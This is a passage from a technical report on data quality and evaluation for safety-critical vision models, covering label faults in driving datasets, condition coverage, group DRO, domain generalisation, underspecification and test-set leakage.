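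They suspect that large models also learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. Part of the reversal may also come from how they chose the images. The software flagged an image when ResNet-50's predictions conflicted with the image's label, and the correction was the label that those predictions favoured. This gives an advantage to ResNet-50 and perhaps to closely related models. The comparison uses accuracy over all classes, so it does not show which model makes the more dangerous errors.

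### Random and systematic label faults

Other experiments seem to show that wrong labels hardly matter. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. A network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels for each correct one, accuracy was 85%.

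Random faults largely cancel out. With ten digits, a random label is right one time in ten, so if 100 random labels are added for each correct one, there are on average 11 right labels and 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. The right answer is still the most frequent one, although 89% of the labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. This holds only when the faults are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

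Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven faults, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. Results stayed similar until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. The wrong labels could depend on the digit but not on the individual image, so the experiments did not test the snow problem. They also excluded deliberate falsification, which is a particular concern for language models that learn from public web text. The experiments kept all correct labels and added wrong ones, whereas in an ordinary project each wrong label replaces a right one.

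A small number of systematic faults can do more harm than a huge number of random ones. Suppose a data set has 50,000 images of stop signs, 200 of them covered in snow, and the labellers overlook 120 of those 200. Only 0.24% of the labels are wrong, but 60% of the snowy images are labelled "no stop sign", and a model that learns this pattern will miss snow-covered signs. If the test set has the same faults, it will favour this dangerous model, which scores 60% on the snowy images, over a perfect model, which scores only 40%.

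The overall rate of label faults is a poor measure of safety. A team should check samples from each important condition separately, especially those in which people find the object hard to see.

### Unmarked objects in driving data

Recent work has moved from pictures with a single label to street scenes with many objects. The most common fault in these scenes is an unlabeled object. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues had crowd workers relabel four public data sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The table gives the number of missing objects as a percentage of the original labels.

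| Data set | All missing objects | Only objects at least 40 pixels high with clear agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| KITTI (streets) | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The first figure for KITTI is inflated because it includes objects in areas that the original labellers marked as "don't care". The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because small objects are often just distant ones. With KITTI's camera, an adult roughly 30 metres away is about 40 pixels high, and SMIRK, the emergency-braking system, is meant to detect pedestrians up to 80 metres away. When experts checked samples of the new labels, they found that 4% to 12% of visible objects were still missing, depending on the data set.

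An unlabelled pedestrian affects both training and testing. In training, the algorithm treats the person as background and penalises the model for detecting them. In testing, a failure to detect the person isn't counted as a miss, and a correct detection is counted as a false one. The measured miss rate therefore covers only people whom the labellers noticed, so it can be too low, as can any statistical bound that developers calculate from it.

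Software helps less with labels for object detection than with single labels. The 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed, and that even the best automatic methods overlooked up to 66% of these faults. Such methods compare the labels with the output of an object detector, so they have little chance of finding a pedestrian whom both the labellers and the detector missed. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* describes a newer method that learns from simulated faults, and reports that it did better than earlier methods on both simulated and real faults in a 2025 evaluation. But in the 2026 comparison, methods that did well on simulated faults had difficulty with real ones.

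As in the ImageNet study, better labels changed the models' scores but mostly not their order. That may not hold when the models' scores are close. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shifted the boxes in the validation data of Argoverse 2, another driving data set, by errors of the size found in a few real sequences. One detector's scores fell by more than the margin that had once put it in first place.

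These studies are more relevant to safety than the ImageNet work, since an unlabeled pedestrian is an obvious concern. But they counted label faults and changes in the scores, and none measured whether a model trained on corrected labels would miss fewer pedestrians on the road.

### Completeness: covering combinations of conditions

To find conditions that are missing from the data, a team needs to list the conditions and count the images for each, because reviewing labels cannot reveal them. In the traffic-sign example from Hawkins, rain, fog and glare have four values each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are up to 74,304 combinations of sign and conditions. Even if each of the team's roughly 52,000 images showed a different one, more than 22,000 would have no image. Some of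 these are impossible, but real images also cluster in ordinary weather, so there are probably many gaps that matter.

The usual solution is to cover every combination of two conditions instead of every combination of all six. For example, pairwise coverage requires at least one image with heavy rain and a damaged sign, and at least one with heavy rain and darkness, but it does not require an image with all three. Each image covers 15 pairs, which keeps the number of images low. Three-way coverage requires every combination of three conditions.

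| Coverage | Combinations of the six conditions | Minimum images | Combinations including sign class | Minimum images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 183 | 16 | 1,086 | 172 |
| Triples | 847 | 64 | 8,716 | 688 |
| Everything | 1,728 | 1,728 | 74,304 | 74,304 |

The minimum number of images for pairs and triples is a lower limit. For example, rain and fog alone have 16 combinations, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 images.

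Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three or more conditions, such as Hawkins's hard case of a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A data set can include every pair of these conditions without including all three in one image. If the sign also has to be a stop sign, even three-way coverage does not guarantee an example. Testers of conventional software accept such gaps because most failures there depend on only one or two settings. This assumption is less safe for a neural network, which computes its output from the whole image.

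Coverage is also weak evidence about the error rate. If a model misses 20% of signs under some combination, it still has an 80% chance of passing a test with one image. The table also contains only what somebody thought to include. Snow is not among the six conditions, so a snow-covered sign would at best count as an obscured one, and the team could fill every cell without any photographs of snow.

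### Balance: different needs for training and testing

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. If 1% of the signs have snow on them, a model can reach a low average error and still perform badly on those signs. Over-sampling counters this by using the rare images more often in training, and giving them more weight in the loss function has much the same effect. Neither method adds information, so a model trained 25 times as often on the same 40 snowy images may memorise them and still fail on new ones.

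Over-sampling also distorts the model's output probabilities. Suppose half of the training images show a stop sign, but only 1 in 1,000 images on the road does. When the model assigns a probability of 50% to a stop sign, the correct probability on the road is only about 0.1%. Developers have to correct the probabilities or raise the threshold at which the car reacts. Otherwise the model will miss fewer signs but report many more false ones. That may be acceptable for a sign detector, but for an emergency brake like SMIRK, a false detection can be as deadly as a miss.

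A test set balanced between rare and common cases gives the wrong failure rate. For example, if 1% of signs on the road have snow on them, a model that misses 20% of snowy signs and 1% of all others has a true miss rate of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.2%. On a test set in which half the signs are snowy, it would miss 10.5%, almost nine times as many. If the over-sampled cases were easier than the rest, the measured rate would be too low instead.

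For this reason, Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data the way one balances the training data. But a purely natural mixture may contain too few examples of a rare condition to reveal a fault. Among 1,000 signs from the road, only about 10 would be snowy, and a model that misses 20% of snowy signs would have an 11% chance of getting all 10 right. With 500 snowy signs, the team could measure that miss rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Over-sampling the rare condition in the test therefore often makes sense, as long as the team weights the results by real frequency afterwards. That requires knowing how often the condition occurs, which varies by region and season.

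### Synthetic data

A team that cannot collect enough images of a condition can generate them. Hawkins's team used generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, and it checked random samples of the AI-generated images. Hawkins gives no figures on whether the detector then missed fewer signs in real rain.

A simulated image of fog can look plausible and still be wrong. In real fog, an object's contrast falls with distance d roughly as e^(−βd), where β depends on the fog's density. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, so a sign keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 metres but only 9% at 80 metres. A crude filter that halves the contrast everywhere makes near signs too faint and distant ones much too clear. A model could do well on such images and still miss distant signs in real fog, which a car needs to see early.

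A person who checks samples may notice this error but miss subtler ones, such as a texture that an image generator leaves in every picture. If most of the heavy-rain images are synthetic, the model may learn to recognise signs in images with that texture rather than in real rain. Verification data from the same generator would hide the problem, as data from SMIRK's simulator could. It is therefore sensible to reserve the few real images of a rare condition for testing. Teams can also compare the miss rates on real and synthetic images for a condition with plenty of both, such as light rain.

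### Data cascades

Many data problems only become visible after release. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and Africa, working in fields such as health, road safety and conservation. They call a data problem a "data cascade" when its consequences build up in later stages of a project. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two to three years to surface.

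In one Indian road-safety project, wind and rain could shift the cameras slightly, and the model then failed to detect traffic violations. Models for eye disease that were trained on clean images failed on images with specks of dust. An anti-poaching project predicted where poachers would strike, but after rangers objected, the team discovered that most past attacks were missing from its data.

Checking labels would have found none of these faults, because the labels could all have been correct. A table of conditions might have included dust, but only if someone had thought of it. The practitioners often had no direct measure of data quality and instead relied on the model's accuracy, which stays high as long as the test data has the same gaps as the training data. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, involving people who know the field, such as the rangers, from early on could have prevented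 many cascades.

This is the only one of these studies that deals with harm in actual use, but it relies on what practitioners remembered and chose to report. The researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts and did not count wrong outputs or injuries. The 92% is a share of interviewees, so it does not measure how many projects fail because of their data.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) examines labelling errors at six companies and four research institutes in Europe that work on automated driving. It traces how errors arise and spread when one organisation labels the data and another builds the model, and sorts them into a classification that companies can use to review their suppliers. Practitioners judged the classification useful for finding the causes of errors, but their judgement is not a measured drop in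 failures.

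## Which training methods reduce errors on rare and unfamiliar cases?

Models can fail on rare cases, which have few examples in the training data (such as stop signs at night), and on unfamiliar cases, which are unlike anything in the data (such as roads in another country). Training methods can greatly reduce errors on rare cases if developers know which cases matter and can mark them in the data. On unfamiliar cases, specialised methods have mostly done no better than careful ordinary training. More varied data has helped more, and so has starting from a model already trained on a very large collection of images.

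### What the average hides

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss ℓ is a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. With n training examples, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i and yᵢ is its label. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation.

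The average error rate hides failures in rare conditions, such as snow-covered signs or night driving. If 1% of a car's images were taken at night, and the model errs on 20% of these and on 1% of the daytime images, its average error rate is still only 1.19%. A team that relied on the average would even reject an improvement that halved the night error rate to 10% but raised the daytime rate to 1.2%, because the average would rise to 1.29%.

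Learning theory has the same gap. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, gives a standard bound for the case where training chooses among C possible models and the chosen one makes no errors on m training examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is then at most

(1/m) · (ln C + ln(1/δ))

The bound holds because a model with a true error rate of ε has only a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of getting all m training examples right, which is small when m is large. But the bound limits only the average error rate, so if 1% of the images are taken at night, a model with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1% could still fail on all of them. A team could apply the bound to the night images alone, but m would then be 100 times smaller and the bound 100 times weaker.

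### Shortcuts

Training for a low average loss also rewards shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of cows, which stand on grass in most photographs. A network that relies on grass will get most of these photographs right but miss a cow on a beach.

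In one experiment, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules gave the right answer: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Testing it only on pictures of the original kind could not have shown which of the three rules it had learned.

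The usual classification loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right class, helps to explain why networks learn shortcuts. If grass alone lets the network assign 99% to "cow", the loss is 0.01, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 50%, so learning the shape of a cow would reduce the loss very little. The few cows on beaches each have a high loss but hardly affect the average. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions, and that larger data sets rarely remove shortcuts. For example, most cows would still be on grass in a set of a million photographs.

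Developers can block shortcuts they know about. For example, a convolutional network, which searches for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used the location of the stars. The National Academies suggest designing training data to break correlations that developers can anticipate, for instance by including cows on beaches. They consider it an open research problem to prevent, or even detect, shortcuts that nobody has anticipated.

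### Weighting errors by harm

If some errors are more dangerous than others, developers can multiply each loss by a weight cᵢ that reflects the harm:

(1/n) Σ cᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If missing a stop sign is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a model that estimates the probability of a sign as p should report one whenever 100 · p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds about 1%. As with over-sampling, the model will miss fewer signs but raise many more false alarms, so the method suits functions in which one kind of error is fairly harmless.

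The National Academies define risk as harm multiplied by probability. They want public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then train a model to keep the risk below a set limit under a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. This is a research proposal, and few public data sets exist for safety-critical uses. Someone would also have to quantify each harm, which may be harder than training the model.

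### Training for the worst group

A different approach replaces the average over all examples with the loss of whichever group does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises

max L_g over all groups g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss after every step, and uses these weights in the next update of the model. It takes less than 5% more computing time than ordinary training.

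Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three data sets with known shortcuts. They built one, Waterbirds, by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model predicts the hair colour of celebrities, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut.

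| Training method | Waterbirds, average accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Drawing equally from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO cut the error rate in the worst group from 36.3% to 8.6%, while the average error rate rose from 3.0% to 6.5%. A car maker might well accept that trade if the rare group were pedestrians at night, but the extra errors fall on ordinary cases, which are far more common. Sampling equally from each group is simpler and gave most of the benefit on the two image tasks. On the sentence task, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rare group.

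Group DRO also needs a limit on how closely the network fits the training data. With the usual settings, the networks classified nearly every training example correctly in every group, so group DRO had little left to improve. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the CelebA test set. Harm weights have the same problem, because a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by 100. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or added a strong penalty that keeps the network from fitting every example. The network then gets some training examples wrong, and the training method determines which ones. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO.

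The main drawback is that developers must record the group of every training example and, as with tables of conditions, can include only groups they have thought of. The National Academies also warn that a model trained to withstand every assumed condition can become so conservative that it performs poorly.

### Data augmentation

In data augmentation, developers train the model on altered copies of the training images, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured ones, and keep the original labels. Training then minimises the average loss ℓ(f(T(x)), y) over the examples (x, y) and random alterations T. Adversarial training is similar but uses the small alterations that increase the loss most instead of random ones.

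*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal". If the colours in the training images vary at random, the model learns to rely less on colour. This helps if the removed feature was a shortcut and hurts if it was useful. Random colours are probably harmless for a pedestrian detector, but red is one of the best clues to a stop sign. Mirroring can create a label fault, because it turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right" and leaves the label unchanged.

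The evidence is mixed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which training with artificial blur improved results on photographs with real blur. It also cites a method that made models more robust on a standard image collection but consistently less robust on satellite images. Geirhos and colleagues report that varying colours, textures and lighting in a simulator helps robots a lot when they move to the real world.

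MixStyle, a method that blends the visual styles of images from different sources, can reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.9% on one collection of everyday photographs, but lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 34.0% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. As with synthetic data, a team should therefore check the effect on real images.

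### Unfamiliar places: DomainBed and WILDS

Researchers call a source of data, such as one hospital or one city, a domain. Domain generalisation means training on several domains so that the model works in a new one. Most specialised methods are designed to learn features that stay the same across the training domains, since these may also hold in new ones. CORAL penalises the network if the means and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

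Until 2020, developers of new methods regularly reported progress, but they used different networks, data and settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions, using a test collection called DomainBed. For each of seven data sets, they hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 67.0% on the hidden domains, and the best specialised method, CORAL, reached 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that earlier comparisons underestimated ordinary training because they used smaller networks, weaker augmentation and less careful tuning.

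In Colored MNIST, one of the seven data sets, the colour of a digit was artificially linked to its label, and the link changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.2% accuracy there, against 58.5% for ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the hidden domain. When they used data from the training domains instead, both methods got about 52%. A team with no data from the new domain could not have found the settings that gave IRM its advantage.

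DomainBed includes some artificial tasks, such as recognising cartoons after training on photographs and paintings. Koh and colleagues collected ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice and tested ordinary training, CORAL, IRM and group DRO. Four of the ten are:

| Task and shift | Ordinary training, comparison without the shift | Ordinary training, with the shift | Best specialised method, with the shift |
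|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Animals in wildlife photographs, new cameras (F1 score) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Toxic online comments, worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |

On eight of the ten data sets, no specialised method beat ordinary training. The only large improvement was on the data set of online comments, where group DRO reached 70.0%. The difficult groups in that set appeared in the training data, though rarely, so the model did not have to handle anything new.

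Data from the new conditions helped much more. The 48.6% for satellite images comes from models trained partly on images from the later years, with the training set kept at about the same total size. Replacing part of the data added 16 points, while none of the three algorithms added any. For similar reasons, Condurache recommends collecting data throughout a model's life, especially where the model performs badly. The new data makes unfamiliar conditions familiar, and collecting it is often the cheaper solution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really needed to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of them.

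Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which the shift caused a large drop in accuracy, so these results do not imply that accuracy falls sharply in every new place. They left out several data sets without a large drop, including one on recognising objects in driving images from different locations. They also found that shifts can reinforce each other. In the satellite images, the differences between regions appeared only when the years changed as well, so testing one change at a time would have missed them.

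### Large pretrained models

The experiments in 2019 and 2020 mostly used fairly small networks such as ResNet-50. Developers now often start from much larger models and adapt them to their task, which is called fine-tuning. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) lists versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, among the most widely used starting points.

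Newer pretrained models do much better on some of the old tests. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy in DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for one of the newer models, using a method that also tells the classifier which domain an image comes from. This method usually beats ordinary training on pooled data, but it has little or no advantage with the largest models. On PACS, the choice of pretrained model seems to matter more than the training method.

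Large models may still fail on unfamiliar cases. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard tests are too easy for these models, possibly because similar images were already in the pretraining data. If CLIP has seen many cartoons, for example, a cartoon doesn't test how it handles unfamiliar images. A good score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions missing from its pretraining data, and developers who did not train the original model may be unable to find out which conditions those are.

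The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) found that fine-tuning the whole model works best on difficult data such as TerraIncognita, but accuracy under large distribution shifts is still only around 60%. Methods that use less compute by training only a small added component do slightly better on easy tasks but fall far behind on difficult ones.

Papers on new specialised methods continue to report progress. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* claims an improvement of 6.4 points over ordinary training on TerraIncognita, starting from 43.8%. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 47.2% in 2020 with ordinary training and the same type of network, which reduces the gain to about 3 points. Weak baselines, which they criticised, are evidently still a problem. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*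 (2026) raises the same concern about models that combine several kinds of input.

### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

Models trained with the same method can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave very differently in use.

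For example, early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person is infectious. β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only about 5%. More precise data on early growth would not show which pair is right.

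The same pattern appears in real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, using mainly British participants in a large medical database. The models did about equally well on other British participants, but their results on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between the two groups' scores was only 0.135, so for non-British participants, choosing the model with the best British score would have been little better than picking one at random.

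Researchers trained 50 copies of the neural network ResNet-50 on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the network's initial values. Each copy classified about 75.9% of the ordinary test images correctly, give or take 0.11 points, but the copies differed substantially on images with a distribution shift. The researchers also found differences among 30 copies of a larger network trained from one pretrained model, so starting from a pretrained model does not remove the problem.

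The copies have different weaknesses, which means the training data did not force the network to learn a particular shortcut. If it had, every copy would have the same weakness. One benefit is that some copies may be more robust than others without scoring lower on the ordinary test.

Koh and colleagues found less of this effect. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points with a shift and 2.0 points without, excluding two data sets where small groups made the results noisy. They suggest that training on many domains and using shifted data to select models may have narrowed the range of resulting models. On the tumour images from a new hospital, however, the standard deviation was 6.4 points, so two runs of the same training process would differ by about 7 points on average.

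### Training several copies

The practical rule is to train several copies with different random seeds and compare them on more than the test score. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that are useful for this:

- Separate scores for subgroups, such as signs at night or in snow.
- Scores on shifted data, such as images from a different camera.
- Matched images that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the background, to see whether the answer changes.

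If the copies do about equally well on all of these, the team has some reason to expect the same from the next training run. If their results differ, evidence about one copy does not apply to another, which matters whenever developers retrain a model for an update. Testing a handful of copies can still miss a problem. If one training run in five produces a serious weakness, there is a 33% chance that none of five copies has it.

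The team can also use the stress tests to choose a copy, but researchers disagree about which data is best for this. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with models selected on data from the training domains, and 63.8% with models selected on domains held out from training. Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of these 3.2 points. On the real shifts in WILDS, selecting on data from domains outside training worked at least as well, so it is probably the better choice in practice. Either way, the final test needs data that wasn't used to choose the copy.

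Instead of choosing one copy, a team can combine them in an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from M copies:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

Suppose the five copies of a model in an ensemble give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 that an image shows a snow-covered stop sign. The average is 0.45, so the car can treat the image as doubtful and slow down. The last copy alone would have given a 95% probability that there was no sign. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles effectively detected unfamiliar inputs and lowered the confidence of predictions for them.

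The ensemble's loss, −ln p, is never higher than the average loss of its members, although the best member may do better alone. Five copies need five times as much computing, both in training and in the car. The benefit depends on the copies making different errors, but if none of the training images showed snow, all five may confidently miss a sign in the snow.

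## When can a held-out test be trusted?

A held-out test gives a reliable error rate if the test set is new to the model and its developers, represents the application scope, and has correct labels. Wrong labels can hide a model's misses, as when pedestrians are left unmarked in driving data. The first two conditions are easy to violate without noticing, because violating them usually makes the model look better, and few teams investigate a good result.

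### How leakage happens

Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or information that won't be available in real use, reaches the model during development. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types, many of which come from doing ordinary steps in the wrong order.

Preprocessing is a common way for test data to leak into the training set. Before training, developers copy rare images, rescale values or fill gaps, and it is convenient to do this to the whole data set at once. Suppose a team has 40 images of snowy signs, copies each of them 25 times and then sets aside a random fifth of all images for testing. Almost every snowy test image now has copies in the training set, so the test measures whether the model remembers those 40 images. Splitting the data before copying avoids the problem.

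The leak is harder to spot when software fills in missing values. If it estimates them from all the data, including the test answers, the estimates contain information about those answers. According to *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, a number of neuroimaging papers may have a similar fault, because the researchers compressed the whole data set into fewer variables before splitting it.

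Leakage also occurs when data from the same source is in both the training and test sets. A car camera that takes ten images a second records 50 images of a sign in five seconds. If developers assign these images to the two sets at random, almost every sign in the test set will also be in the training set. A model that misses 1% of images of familiar signs and 10% of images of new ones will then have a test error rate of about 1%, but it will miss 10% in a town where the signs are new to it. The same problem occurs in medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. Both sets contained images of the same patients, although the model was meant for new patients.

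A model can also rely on a feature that it should not have. In another of their examples, a model predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Doctors would not have this information yet for a new patient, and if they did, they would not need the model.

The last common form of leakage is using future data to predict the past. Suppose a train operator wants to predict which doors will fail, and randomly splits its records from 2020 to 2025 into training and test sets. In 2023, one batch of door motors began to fail everywhere. The model learns from later records that this batch is bad, so it predicts the batch's first failures when they appear in the test set. In real use, it could not have learned this before those failures, because the later records would not yet exist.

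Kapoor and Narayanan also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage. For example, a study on diagnosing autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest. Omitting them makes the score too high, although this isn't leakage in the strict sense because no information from the test set reaches the model.

### Leakage in 17 scientific fields

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in research that uses data-driven models. The reviews report leakage in all 17 fields they cover, from radiology to computer security, affecting 294 papers. An earlier version of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), has a higher total of 329 papers and shows how much the fields differ. Reviewers found errors in all 17 papers they examined on satellite imaging, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

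The survey includes only fields where someone had already found errors, so these figures do not give the share of all papers with leakage. But most of the reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Several papers had claimed that complex models were far better at this than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Of 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and had published all their code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models performed better. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two incorrectly reused a data set with filled-in values, and one used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

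After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage errors, the complex models' advantage over simple ones disappeared in three papers and nearly disappeared in the fourth. They measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random case with a civil war than to a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the fourth paper, the complex model's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected the simple models too, but it had raised the complex models' scores more.

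All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading them. Similarly, an assessor who gets only a test report for a safety-related model cannot check for leakage without the data and code. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers justify their split, their features and their choice of test data. The form would have exposed the errors in all four papers if the researchers had filled it in correctly, but checking that they had would also require the code.

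This evidence is about research papers, and leakage may be rarer or more common in products. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers, notes that most demonstrations of leakage come from research on methods rather than prospective trials. Unlike many scientists, engineers can also try the model on a small scale in real use, where the leaked information is missing. For a safety function, such a trial is acceptable only if the model's errors can do no harm, for instance if a car records what the model would have done while a person drives.

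### Using a test set again and again

A test set that is free of leakage at first can become unreliable through repeated use. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 images, and each version has a true error rate of 10%. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the lowest measured rate will be about 7.6%, and the team will understate the true error rate by about a quarter if it reports that figure.

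The bias can be greater if developers use the results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label of +1 or −1. The labels had nothing to do with the attributes, so no model could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They then picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also correlated with it in the test set, and built a model in which these attributes voted on the label. With 500 attributes, the model was right in over 63% of the test cases.

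The size of the error follows from the numbers. The chance correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the analyst kept attributes whose correlation was at least this strong, and in the same direction, in both sets. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass by luck. Their average correlation in the test set is about 0.015, which is useless for one attribute. But the 500 votes together have an average lead of 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6 in the right direction, against a random spread of √500 ≈ 22.4, so the expected accuracy is

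Φ(7.6 / 22.4) ≈ 63%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new data, the lead is zero and the accuracy 50%. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes and judged the model with the same data.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets developers reuse a test set safely. The developers never see the test data and can only submit questions, such as how accurate a certain model is. For each question, the algorithm does the following:

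1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the *training* accuracy. The developers learn only that the model has not overfitted much.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

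Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, using differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can depend on any single data point. This prevents developers from adapting a model to the peculiarities of the test set. The number of questions they can ask can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of the questions concern overfitted models. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still build a good model.

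Thresholdout is too coarse for a final safety figure. With a threshold of 4 points, its answer can be wrong by about that much, which is too large an error if the model may miss at most 1 sign in 1,000. The required test set size grows with 1/τ², where τ is the tolerance, and for a tolerance of 0.1 points this factor alone is a million. Thresholdout is better suited to the validation set, which developers have to use many times.

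### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

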